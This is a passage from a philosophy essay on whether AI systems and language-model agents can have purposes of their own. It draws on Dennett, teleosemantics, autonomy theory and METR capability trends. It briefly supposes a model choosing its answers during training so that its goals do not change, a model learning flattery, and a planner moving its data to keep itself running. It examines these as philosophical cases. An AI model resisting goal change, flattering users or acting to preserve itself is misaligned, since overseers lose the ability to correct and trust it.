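Dennett's intentional stance, which Levin adapted, starts instead from what an observer gains by treating something as having goals. As Dennett explains in *True Believers* (1981), the observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If a woman on the telephone asks someone to bring home a bottle of wine within the hour, anyone listening can predict that a car will pull up and somebody will get out with a bottle. Martian physicists who knew about every particle for miles around could predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

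Dennett argues that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, and all of them will have much the same effect on the market. The pattern that unites them is there whether or not anyone notices it. People are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. It doesn't work for everything. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, predicts nothing that people didn't already know.

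For Dennett, to have beliefs and goals is to be a system that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail. A thermostat is about the simplest case. It hardly has beliefs about rooms, even if one might say it believes the room is too cold, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines giving it a way to see shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop for fuel. None of these additions is a metabolism, but each reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes its states more definitely about heating this room.

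Dennett thinks the intentional stance works on clams, and it should work to a limited extent on bacteria. It is much more useful with a language-model agent. Nobody can tell from the billions of numbers inside the model what the agent will do when a flight is full. But if its task is to get someone to Boston by Friday, it will probably look for another flight or a train.

A critic who finds these accounts too generous could use a test from *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, in which a goal must unify behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal passes because it seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. A simple thermostat fails because one mechanism explains everything it does. A bacterium does poorly for much the same reason, while a language-model agent that can use a browser, an email account and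 a telephone does rather well.

Dennett's method tells the observer to work out a system's beliefs partly from its purpose, which seems to assume what needs explaining. He can answer that observers may try out several purposes and keep the one that predicts best. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) raises a broader doubt about views of roughly this kind, which she thinks tend, when pressed, to turn into one of the positions they were supposed to replace. If the goals depend on the observer's interests, those interests need explaining. If they depend on a real pattern, one can ask what in the system produces it, and a defender of self-maintenance can answer that self-maintenance does.

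### The frog and the black dot

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. The thing is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Bergman lists the obvious candidates for what the frog's brain state is about: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the state is about flies or food, but not if it is about small, dark, moving objects.

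Selection theorists can use this case against the self-maintenance views. On those views, the frog should keep itself going, which explains why starvation is bad for it. But one pellet rarely kills a frog, and one missed fly matters even less, so this norm doesn't seem to be enough to choose among the three candidates. The problem is worse for human thought. Someone who adds 68 and 57 and gets 5 has made a mistake, even if their survival doesn't depend on the sum. A planner's goals can be just as specific, so a theory that only distinguishes staying alive from dying can't be used to identify them.

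Defenders of the selection account disagree about the same frog, although the account was supposed to handle it better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan thinks the frog's state is about food, because snapping helped its ancestors only when there was food to catch. Neander thinks it is about something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at its own leg does. Jerry Fodor thought that selection could not settle the matter if flies and small dark things always went together. Training raises the same problem. If the helpful answers in a model's training were always the flattering ones too, it is hard to say whether the model learned to aim for helpfulness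 or flattery.

An organizational theorist can reply that the norm applies to parts as well as to the whole animal. The frog's visual system helps keep the frog, and therefore itself, alive only when the tongue brings back food. This explains why snapping at a pellet is a mistake without appealing to the frog's ancestors. An example from *Teleosemantics*, which defends a selection account, supports this reply. Vervet monkeys respond to one alarm call by running into trees, to another by looking up and to a third by looking down. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those are the predators each response helps the monkey survive. A coarse norm like survival can therefore give signals precise contents when the responses to them differ. This works well for alarm calls and fairly well for frogs, but it explains little about arithmetic.

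Enactivists can question whether the frog's state has to be about exactly one thing, since they don't think the frog has an inner picture of its prey. But they need to explain how the encounter can go wrong from the frog's point of view. Buckner offers something close to this, and names the philosopher Mark Bickhard as a forerunner. On Buckner's theory, a state is about whatever a learning system gets better at tracking as it corrects its own failed predictions. A bird that learns to ignore pellets is tracking food, whereas a frog that never stops snapping at them has shown no sign of tracking food. This is a good answer to the charge of coarseness, but neural networks correct their predictions too, so an enactivist who accepts the theory needs another reason to deny that machines have purposes.

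### What history leaves out

Defenders of self-maintenance object in turn that a system's history doesn't settle what matters to it now. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, molecules form an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This "Swampman" has no ancestors and has learned nothing. On a purely historical account, his heart is not for pumping and he doesn't want anything, even though he behaves just as Davidson would. In an informal survey for *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, this case was the most important reason naturalist philosophers gave for rejecting such accounts. A self-maintenance theorist can still say that Swampman's heart is for pumping, since pumping keeps him alive.

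The same problem would arise if a random number generator produced an exact copy of a trained language model by chance. On the selection account, the copy would have no goals, even though it would plan just as well as the original, which would have them. A selection theorist can reasonably reply that such unlikely cases shouldn't determine whether we accept a theory. The feedback and interpretation accounts avoid the problem because they base purposes on what a system does now.

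Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is harder to dismiss, because it involves no coincidence of that kind. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. They thereby happen to escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because of this. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state in a kimu's brain means something like "fewer snorf this way" and does not represent red. But the kimu would run eagerly toward a red flag planted among the snorf, so it seems more natural to say that they want to see red and know nothing about snorf. Neander's version of the selection account gives that answer, because it makes what a state represents depend on what the animal can respond to as well as on what benefited its ancestors.

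The rat that has learned to avoid corn is a problem for both sides. Millikan can say that the rat is trying to avoid corn, an autonomy theorist can say that it needs corn, and both seem right. A starving rat is alive and has something at stake, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that only living creatures with something at stake have purposes. But nobody could infer what the rat is trying to do from what would keep it alive.

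## Whether foresight must inherit its purpose from self-maintenance

The corn-avoiding rat's aim no longer matches what would be good for it. The argument against purposes in AI works only if the two match, because its first step makes having a purpose depend on outcomes mattering to the system, and its second makes mattering depend on self-maintenance. Foresight is the hardest case for both steps, since a planner can aim at things unrelated to its own upkeep.

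### What a planner can borrow

Suppose a flood cuts off a town, and a relief agency asks an AI system to get food there by Friday. Using a map, a weather forecast and drone pictures, the system predicts that the bridge on the short route will be under water by Thursday. It therefore sends the trucks over a mountain pass and arranges for fuel to be waiting at a depot halfway. The claim that this system only borrows its purposes could be about its content, its goals or its stakes.

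A plan's content is what the plan is about. The system seems to have a good deal of content of its own, because when a drone finds snow blocking the pass, the system changes the entry for the pass in its map and looks for another route. That ties the entry to a particular road whether or not anybody reads the map. If the map were only a table of numbers, the agency's staff would supply the content by reading the numbers as roads, and with other labels the same table could describe the pipes in a brewery.

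The agency gave the system its main goal, the delivery, and the system worked out the rest from it, including using the depot, without being told to. The depot is worth using only because of the delivery, so if the agency called off the delivery, there would be no reason to send fuel there.

A planner has a stake in a plan if failure would be bad for the planner itself. If the trucks end up in the river, the town goes hungry and the agency gets the blame, but the planning system runs on as before. The system therefore has no stake in the delivery, though the people it serves do.

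Having a goal of one's own, having something at stake and having a plan don't always go together. A driver hired for the trip also gets his goal from the agency, but he can drown. A newborn baby in the town has as much at stake as anyone but has no plan. So showing that the system has nothing to lose doesn't yet show that its plan is about nothing, or that it isn't really aiming at the town.

Step 1 of the argument links goals to stakes, and how plausible it is depends on what "matter" means. If an outcome matters to a system whenever the system adjusts its behaviour to bring the outcome about, then outcomes matter to the relief planner, but also to a thermostat. The step therefore has to mean that failure would be bad for the system. But people have many purposes that don't meet this condition. A woman with a few weeks to live changes her will to pay for the restoration of a marsh. Restoring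 the marsh is her own purpose, but if the work fails ten years later, that is bad for the birds and perhaps for the neighbours, and it is hard to see how it is bad for her.

Some philosophers do think the dead can be harmed when their wishes fail. On their view, the failure is bad for her because she wanted the marsh restored. Her goal creates her stake in the outcome, whereas step 1 requires the stake to come first. If wanting something were enough to give one a stake in it, a machine that really had a goal would have a stake too.

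The better defence is that a purpose need not have a stake of its own, as long as outcomes can be good or bad for whoever has the purpose, as they can for the dying woman. This is the weaker form of the constitutive claim, which lets a creature have any goal provided that it maintains itself. Its defenders must then explain why someone needs a stake in food and air before she can have a goal about a marsh.

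### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers have argued about borrowing mainly in connection with intentionality. This is their word for being about something, and it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A thought about Paris has intentionality, and so does the word "Paris" on a road sign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the intentionality of pictures, signposts and words seems to come from the minds that produce them. John Searle calls the mind's own intentionality intrinsic. Klawitter explains in *Intentionality of perception* that, on Searle's account, even speech has only derived intentionality, which rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the speaker's mind. John Haugeland called the unborrowed kind original.

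Critics of AI compare computers to road signs. They argue that a program's states are about flights or chess pieces only because programmers meant them to be. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) calls this one of the most influential arguments against the claim that computers can think.

The argument that a machine's intentionality is borrowed differs from the argument about self-maintenance, although both involve borrowing. Searle thought that intrinsic intentionality depends on the causal powers of brains, but he did not define those powers in terms of self-maintenance. Haugeland came closer to the metabolic view when he complained that computers "don't give a damn". He meant that nothing matters to them, which could be true of the relief planner even if every entry in its map were about a real road.

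### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett made a well-known attack on the distinction with a story in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* and again in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to last that long is to lie in a capsule a few degrees above absolute zero until 2401. The sleeper can't count on distant descendants to take an interest, so a machine will have to power and protect the capsule for four hundred years.

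One option is a fixed installation with water and sunlight, which is roughly how plants live, but it can't move if somebody decides to build a motorway there. The sleeper therefore pays for a giant robot that, more like an animal, carries the capsule, watches for danger and looks for energy and repair materials. Other people have done the same, and some of their robots are parasites that would strip this one for parts, so it has to guess quickly which of the others to trust.

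The sleeper can give the robot one ultimate goal, to keep the capsule safe until 2401, but can't foresee what will happen over four centuries. The robot therefore has to set its own subsidiary goals by assessing its condition and what that condition means for the mission. Some of these goals may take a hundred years to pursue, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one and destroy itself in the process.

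Dennett then considers "client centrism", his name for the position that the robot's states have only the meaning they borrow from the sleeper, however far the robot drifts. Anyone who holds it, he argues, should say the same about human beings, because natural selection produced human bodies as machines for preserving genes until they could replicate. Our meanings would then be borrowed from our genes, which he calls "Unmeant Meaners" because nobody meant anything by them. Dennett expects most people to find this unattractive and recommends accepting instead that the robot's intentionality is as real as ours, even though both arose to serve something else.

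Dennett does not extend this to the fixed installation, because its job of protecting the sleeper explains everything it does. The mobile robot is different because it revises its own goals. When Fred Dretske suggested that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it at the moment of its creation, Dennett answered that there is no moment when original intentionality begins, just as there was no first member of a species. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Dretske wanted, since the robot's goal is clearly the sleeper's when it is switched on and much less clearly so three centuries later.

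A client centrist could say that a robot persuaded by another robot now borrows its goal from that robot's client. That account is harder to apply if two robots fight over a valley, agree to divide it, and spend the next century defending a border that neither client would have cared about. Dennett grants that all of a robot's later preferences descend from the ones its client gave it, but descent gives the client only a weak claim to own them. Most people's taste in food is their own even though it descends from their parents' cooking.

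### Whether genes have purposes to lend

Many philosophers dismissed the comparison with genes or ignored it. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett says this astonishes him, because the biology behind the comparison is not controversial. Nanay thinks the biology is where the comparison fails.

One of Nanay's objections uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's claim that selection only eliminates. Suppose a female gains a useful trait by mutation and passes it to her daughter, while the mother's brother lacks the trait and dies. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, and her uncle's death has nothing to do with it. If selection cannot explain why anyone has the traits they have, it can hardly be the source of what their thoughts mean. Neander replies that selection can explain this when it is cumulative, because the survivors of each round supply the material for the next. Nanay leaves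 the dispute open but points out that Dennett needs Neander to be right.

The other objection grants that selection explains our traits and asks whether that would make anything derived. Nanay's shirt is white partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour borrowed. To say that a computer's intentionality is derived is to say something stronger, namely that the designer's work is enough by itself to explain what the computer is for. That is true of a corkscrew. In the case of a heart, selection acted on the hearts of ancestors, so the explanation works only if there is some way to say which present organs are of the same type as theirs:

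- Going by function is circular, because function was the thing to be explained.
- Going by shape excludes malformed hearts, and it struggles with fish, whose hearts have one auricle where a frog's has two.
- Going by descent puts an eagle's wing in the same type as an ancient amphibian's foreleg.

Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not.

This is a serious problem for theories that base function on ancestry. It is less serious for Dennett's robot, which does well by Nanay's own standard. The sleeper's design is not enough to explain why the robot is defending a border in 2300. If a purpose is derived only when the designer's work is enough to explain it, the robot's later purposes aren't derived. Nanay does not deny this, and explicitly says that the argument doesn't show that computers can't think.

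Defenders of self-maintenance can reply to Dennett more simply that genes have no purposes of their own. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that attributing beliefs to natural selection explains nothing, and that selection designs things only in a minimal sense. People therefore can't have derived their purposes from their genes, whereas the robot could have derived its purposes from the sleeper, who really did want to reach 2401.

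That breaks the symmetry Dennett relies on, but it shows only where human purposes did not come from. Autonomy theorists offer a positive account, in which a person's norms come from how the body maintains itself now, whatever its history. Barandiaran (2025) sets out a recent version in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*. He says a theory of agency should not start with robots, because they need people both to design them and to keep them in existence.

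Dennett's robot needs people only for the first of these. It then spends four hundred years finding its own energy and repairing itself. Dennett probably didn't regard this as a concession, since *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994) also describes human beings as "self-controlling, self-sustaining physical mechanisms". But because the robot maintains itself, the story can't show whether purposes require self-maintenance. An autonomy theorist could accept everything Dennett says about the robot and add that its purposes became its own because it had to keep itself going. The story is good evidence that being built for somebody else's benefit does not rule out having purposes of one's own, but it is not evidence about whether a planner that maintains nothing can have them.

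The case becomes a better test if the sleeper also leaves money for a crew to recharge and repair the robot every spring. The robot then no longer has to look for fuel, and it puts all its planning into alliances, threats and the safety of the capsule. If the border in the valley was the robot's own project before, it is hard to see how regular servicing would make it the sleeper's again. The crew does seem to remove any need for the robot to struggle to exist. But the robot keeps its goals even though it has less at stake, which suggests that self-maintenance was never what made those goals its own.

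### A hunger striker, a soldier and a patient

Fictional robots provide limited evidence, because people who disagree about the theory will also disagree about whether the robot has purposes. Human beings are better evidence because everyone agrees that they have purposes, and some of those purposes conflict with survival.

A prisoner refuses food to win the release of other prisoners. She takes water and salt so that she can last longer, starts early enough to be in real danger when a foreign minister visits, and knows roughly when her sight may begin to fail. Her plan takes considerable foresight, and it deprives her metabolism of the food it needs. That need lets her put pressure on the government, because a strike by someone who could live without eating would frighten nobody. But the purpose of the strike is to free other people.

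Unlike a hunger striker, who can still eat if the government gives in, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save four others cannot undo his choice. He also differs from the salmon that dies after spawning, because he may have no children and the four may be unrelated to him. A defender of self-maintenance might say that the act maintains a larger unit, the platoon. But then the norm belongs to the platoon, and the soldier has borrowed his purpose from it. That is awkward for a theory of ownership, since people usually think such an act is as much the soldier's own as anything else he did.

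The third case is a patient who depends on a ventilator, a dialysis machine and a feeding tube, and who spends the afternoon deciding how to divide her business between her sons. Her purposes don't oppose her survival, but she contributes little to keeping herself alive. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a doctor who operates on a patient satisfies a norm that the patient's own organization sets, even though the doctor is the source of the action. They could say the same of the machines here, because her body still determines how much oxygen is enough, and the ventilator supplies it.

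This is a fair description, and it means the patient is not a clean example of purpose without self-maintenance, since nearly all of her cells are still rebuilding themselves. She is more useful as a test of whether ownership varies with self-maintenance. When her kidneys failed and a machine replaced them, her plans for the business did not become slightly less hers. Nothing about how she plans gives any reason to think that ownership is all or nothing, staying complete until the last of the body's closure has gone, though it may be.

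Like the salmon, these cases leave the weaker constitutive claim standing, because the striker, the soldier and the patient are all alive.

### Whether habits and identities can fill the gap

Enactivists can answer the case of the striker without claiming that her strike is good for her body. They hold that habits and skills can maintain themselves as a body does, which they call sensorimotor autonomy. Barandiaran and colleagues add that failing to meet a social norm can affect a person's "socially constructed identity".

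The prisoner has spent years becoming someone who doesn't abandon her friends. Each meal she refuses confirms this to her and to the others, and makes the next one easier to refuse. If she gave in, her body would recover, but she would damage something she has kept going by her own efforts. So she does have a stake in remaining who she is. This persuasively explains why people on hunger strike sometimes find it harder to stop than to continue.

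It fits the soldier badly. His identity as a loyal comrade can't outlast his body, so the act that expresses it also ends it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent may be responding to a tension or an imbalance rather than a direct threat to its existence. But in their account, correcting the imbalance also helps to avert more direct threats, whereas the soldier's act kills him. Their full definition also counts a change as adaptive only if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the agent, and none of the soldier's survive the explosion.

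Enactivists cannot easily reply that the soldier lives on in the memory of the people he saved, because they follow Jonas in distinguishing an identity that a living thing owns from one that other people give it. An identity that exists only in the survivors' memory is of the second kind, which a statue also has.

These difficulties lead to a dilemma about norms that arise above metabolism. If these norms can oppose metabolism, it becomes unclear why they must rest on it. If they can't, there is no explanation for the striker and the soldier.

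Someone could defend the link to self-maintenance by tracing loyalty back to the body. Loyal people had allies, who brought food and protection, so a readiness to make sacrifices spread. This may well be true, but it explains loyalty by past selection, whereas the autonomy theorists set out to explain norms by what a system does now. The alternative is to say that the striker is malfunctioning, as a heart does when it pumps too weakly. But if a theory can account for martyrs only by classing them as ill, something is wrong with the theory.

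Barandiaran and colleagues accept that higher norms can be independent, which fits their view that agency doesn't need a metabolism. But they still require that something maintain itself. The same dilemma then arises for habits and identities, since people can set themselves against those too. Suppose a man who has drunk every evening for twenty years decided an hour ago to stop. His drinking sustains itself about as well as any habit can, yet he has decided against it. An enactivist can say that the decision comes from the rest of his life, from his being a father and a good carpenter, which the drinking threatens. That answer works for the drinker, but it works less well for a convert who wants to leave everything about her old life behind, and it doesn't work for the soldier, who gives up everything at once.

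A defender of metabolism can still argue that only a creature that can starve could care about anything, even if its goals come from culture and may be worth starving for. Barandiaran describes human agency as embodied in nested chemical, neural and social organization, with no sharp boundaries between the levels. He also adopts Jonas's observation that freedom brings need with it. As an agent becomes freer, it depends on more things and becomes more fragile, so a prisoner with a cause can be harmed in more ways than a bacterium can.

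This is probably the best version of the metabolic view, since it accommodates all three cases without calling anybody ill. But "supplies" can mean either that metabolism makes purposes possible or that purposes come from it. A bank loan can make a newspaper's reporting possible, and the newspaper may use the money to investigate the bank, but the purpose of the investigation doesn't come from the loan. If metabolism supplies human purposes only in the first sense, a machine could meet the corresponding condition with a power cable. To establish the second sense, the defender has to show that caring about a cause is itself a form of the body's concern for itself. The striker's concern for her friends seems to be a different concern, and it overrides her body's concern for itself.

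### Foresight without concern

Metabolism is the bottom rung of human foresight in two of the three senses set out at the start. Foresight evolved in creatures that metabolize, and in people it still runs on metabolism. The soldier is a counterexample to the claim that a purpose must serve a self-maintaining system. It could still be true that only self-maintaining systems can have purposes, whatever those purposes are. No example of a living person could refute that, but the arguments for it are about stakes. They make it plausible that failure can't be bad for a system to which nothing can be good or bad, but they don't show that such a system has no goals.

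Even as a claim about stakes, step 2 competes with the view that outcomes matter because of how they are experienced. Having a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic is bad for the patient, although it threatens nothing she needs to live and may save the tooth. The obvious explanation is that it hurts. If pain is enough to make an outcome matter, mattering depends on experience, and self-maintenance is relevant only if experience requires it. That may be true, but it would need its own evidence. Pain evolved because it protected bodies, but the drilling would hurt just as much if pain had never protected anyone.

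Foresight can be more than an imitation even when the system has nothing at stake. The relief planner's forecasts affect what it does, because a different forecast would have sent the trucks a different way. In an imitation, the prediction would have no effect, as when a recorded voice announces that the bridge will flood while the trucks follow a route somebody fixed last week. Barandiaran borrows a relevant test from the philosopher Denis Walsh. When conditions change, an ordinary mechanism that stays the same produces a different effect, whereas a goal-directed system that keeps the same goal uses different means. If snow closes the pass, for example, the planner sends the trucks along the railway line. Barandiaran uses the test to describe organisms, and thinks that in the simplest of them a metabolic organization links the goal and the means. In the planner, a search through possible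 routes links them.

Barandiaran also points out that a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule, can set millions of people moving toward another country, while pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. He takes this gap to show that reasons, a term he uses loosely to include goals and norms, must explain the movement. But an order of a few words, typed to the relief planner, can turn forty loaded trucks around. The energy gap is enormous there too, so such a gap can't be what separates agents with a metabolism from planners without one.

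The planner is therefore more accurately described as having real foresight without concern. It compares possible futures of real roads, and its choice can be right or wrong depending on whether the food arrives. It may even protect itself, for instance by moving its data off a server in the flood's path, because it can't direct the trucks if it stops running. An animal would protect itself for its own sake, or at least for the sake of something it cares about. The planner has reason to stay running only while there are trucks on the road, so it would lose nothing by being switched off on Friday evening, after the food is unloaded.

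## Whether today's AI systems meet the conditions for agency

The relief planner is an invented example that lacks concern by stipulation. Step 3 of the argument against purposes in AI is about real systems, and claims that present ones do not sustain themselves. They have no metabolism, but the 2009 definition of agency doesn't require one. An AI system could satisfy the definition by keeping some other network of processes going. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the definition's three conditions to language models and concludes that they fail individuality and normativity but partly meet interactional asymmetry.

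### The three conditions, one by one

The main example is GPT-3, a 2020 model whose design later models largely follow. It splits text into short chunks called tokens, turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers, and passes the lists through 96 blocks of calculation to produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine each calculation, and they stay fixed afterwards.

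A language model does not meet the individuality condition because it neither produces nor sustains itself. People build it, power it and repair the computers it runs on, and a million conversations leave its weights unchanged. Barandiaran and Almendros say that the model is not the product of its own activity, and that its activity does not even directly affect it.

That is right about a model in use, but training is different. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers affect how its weights change, and some methods also train a model on answers it has revised itself. So a model's activity helps to make it what it is. This still differs from habit, because a typist's skill gets stronger through exercise, whereas a model's tendency gets stronger only if it is rewarded. A model that chose its answers during training to keep its goals from changing would be a more serious candidate for agency,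 because its existing tendencies would be helping to preserve themselves.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models do not meet the normativity condition. An agent's norms come from the risk of falling apart, they say, and nothing a model writes can endanger it. Engineers chose the formula that measured the model's errors in training, and that formula plays no part when the model answers a question. As behavioural evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model can usually find the mistakes in an earlier answer when asked to, but never detects them unprompted.

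Barandiaran and Almendros concede the most to AI systems on the condition of interactional asymmetry. A bare model only responds. In their image, the prompt sets it rolling downhill, with some randomness, to the next token. But each token it adds becomes part of what it responds to next, so it partly reshapes the landscape as it rolls. Developers strengthen this effect by giving a model memory, plans, chances to review its work, tools, and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a carefully built agent can partly escape its reactive nature in this way.

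If an AI model has no purposes, something else must explain why so much of its text looks purposeful. One proposed explanation is that the model is "purpose-structured", because the people who wrote its training texts were trying to do things. Cooks who wanted cakes wrote recipes with the mixing before the baking, and a model trained on thousands of those recipes keeps that order. The model is also "purpose-bounded", because later training on human ratings keeps its output within limits that people recognize as sensible, so someone who asks for a cake recipe gets one. Neither term implies that the model has purposes of its own.

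Barandiaran and Almendros make the same point using derived intentionality, the kind of meaning that road signs have because people give it to them. A model's output derives its meaning from texts, which got theirs from people, so they call it second-order derived intentionality. When a model writes out a plan and then follows it, its later output derives meaning from text the model itself generated, which makes the intentionality third-order.

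This account explains well where the structure in a model's output comes from. But it classifies meanings by their origin, and Dennett's robot is a reason to doubt that a meaning's origin determines whose meaning it is. Suppose a language-model agent plans to fix a program by changing a database, finds the database locked and rewrites the plan. The agent learned what databases are from human writing, much as a child learns what they are from other people. But the new plan is about this particular database because the lock on it changed what the agent did.

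### Weights, sessions, memories and companies

Barandiaran and Almendros remark that it is hard to say what "the system" is with GPT. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing.

What we include in a system's state, S, affects whether it counts as an agent. In the 2009 equations, an agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment, and the change comes from its own state. If S is only the model's weights, it stays the same while the model runs, so it can't explain why the model opened one file at noon and another at one o'clock. If S also includes the text of the session so far, it changes constantly and explains the difference quite well. The table applies the definition to four candidates.

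| Candidate | Does it sustain itself as an individual? | Does it have norms of its own? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | No, a file does nothing | No | No | No |
| One running session | Barely: each output depends on the text so far and adds to it, but other software keeps the loop going | No, its standards come from training and the prompt | Partly, especially with tools | No |
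| Agent with lasting memory files | Partly: notes guide later sessions, which update the notes, but unused notes do not decay | Doubtful: it can add goals, but its existence does not depend on them | Largely | Not on a strict reading |
| Model together with the company that maintains it | Yes: income from the model pays for the staff and computers that keep it running | Yes, such as staying solvent | Yes | Yes, but the agent is the company |

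The stored weights are the easiest case. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, points out that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm any number of times without affecting how well it works. Laboratories also freeze bacteria for years and then revive them, so this can't be the whole difference between algorithms and living things. But a thawed bacterium has to start maintaining itself again or it will die, while a reloaded model doesn't have to maintain itself at all.

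An agent with memory files might look after a shop's website for a year and keep notes on which pages tend to break. It would read the notes at the start of each session and revise them at the end, so the notes and the work would sustain each other, rather like the nodes and the behaviour in Egbert and Barandiaran's robot. However, the robot's nodes fade unless it repeats what it did, while a file on a disk does not fade, though it can go out of date. An agent that neglected its notes would do its job worse, and the owner might then replace it. Its existence would therefore depend on its work, but only because somebody else had decided that it should. Experimenters can create this kind of dependence by giving an agent a budget and ending its run when the money is gone.

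The company meets the conditions for agency for the same reasons a bakery does. Its agency doesn't give the model goals, though the model may have a function within the company. Answering customers' questions would be the model's function under Mossio and colleagues' definition, just as pumping blood is the heart's. But people don't think a heart has goals, and the agent here is the company as a whole, not the model that is part of it.

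Timaite and Castelle (2025) warn in *Agents without Agency* that calling models agents lets companies shift blame for harm onto an opaque neural network, which is a practical reason to insist on including the company. The worry is sensible, and the table supports it, because the only candidate that clearly passes includes the company. They also hold that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, differently in different settings, rather than a property an individual has. This may be the best way to study how responsibility works, but as an account of purposes it leads to the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues described for individuality. Somebody has to do the attributing, and that person's agency can hardly consist in being treated as an agent by someone else.

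### Claims that have aged

Some of the case against AI agency rests on what models could not do when the critics wrote, and models have changed quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks models' time horizons, a measure introduced by *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's tests to tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

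The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error. Real research is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside AI companies with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a strong reason for caution about forecasts, though Naam still calls the models' real abilities impressive. Three of the older claims about them are now in doubt.

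One objection to calling language models agents is that they merely react. Something still has to start them, but an agent given a single instruction for a day's programming may then respond for hours to the results of its own commands. Bacteria respond to stimuli too, and interactional asymmetry is a matter of how much of the later interaction depends on the system. Barandiaran and Almendros also wrote that models that process images lack the loop in which an agent's actions change what it senses next. An agent that operates a web browser has this loop, since it sees a different part of the page when it scrolls down.

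The claim that models have no memory was true of GPT-3, which could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and retained nothing afterwards. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. The comparison is apt, but it suggests that a lack of memory was never the main obstacle to agency. Leonard's goal is plainly his own, even though he has to read his notes to learn what progress he has made. If an AI agent that keeps notes still has no goals of its own, it must lack something else that Leonard has.

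The third claim, that models do not notice their errors unprompted, is false of agents that can test their work. When a programming agent gets an error message, it tries something different without anyone pointing out the mistake. The error message may count as a prompt, but only in the way that the smell of burning prompts a cook, and we still say that the cook noticed the mistake.

The growth in time horizons supports this. Barandiaran and Almendros warned that small errors add up when no human is watching, so that a cake could end up in the fridge instead of the oven despite 98% accuracy. At 98% accuracy per step, with no corrections, a 35-step recipe fails more often than it succeeds. If a model ruins its task at a constant rate, a one-hour horizon means a 50% chance of ruin for every hour's worth of human work. At the pace of METR's original results, the horizon would double three times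 in a year, to eight hours, which would cut that chance to about 8%. To keep up that pace, models must make far fewer serious mistakes, correct more of them, or both.

AI models do less well when nothing checks their answers. Newsroom America describes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The complaint about unnoticed errors is therefore still partly true, but it now applies to matters of judgment rather than to everything a model does.

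The evidence about language has also dated. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue from an enactive standpoint that language is something people do together, and that recorded text captures only part of it. They print a conversation from April 2023 in which ChatGPT lost track of the discussion. They also cite research finding that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification about every 84 seconds, and ask how often a language model has ever done so. These are fair observations about the systems of the time, but developers can reward a model for asking what an ambiguous request means.

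Birhane and McGann also compare using a model to exploring a video game that generates more landscape whenever the player nears the edge. The player learns nothing about the real world from this landscape. The comparison fits a chatbot that only produces text, but it fits badly when an agent's program crashes, because the crash is a real event rather than something the model made up.

Barandiaran and Almendros left open whether a system without genuine agency could efficiently complete tasks with many steps. AI agents now complete such tasks, so either the tasks don't require agency under the 2009 definition or the AI agents have it. Defenders of the definition will surely say that the tasks don't require agency, which seems right. But if completing these tasks doesn't show that a model has agency, defenders can't treat its failures as signs that it lacks agency.

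### Relevance in a large world

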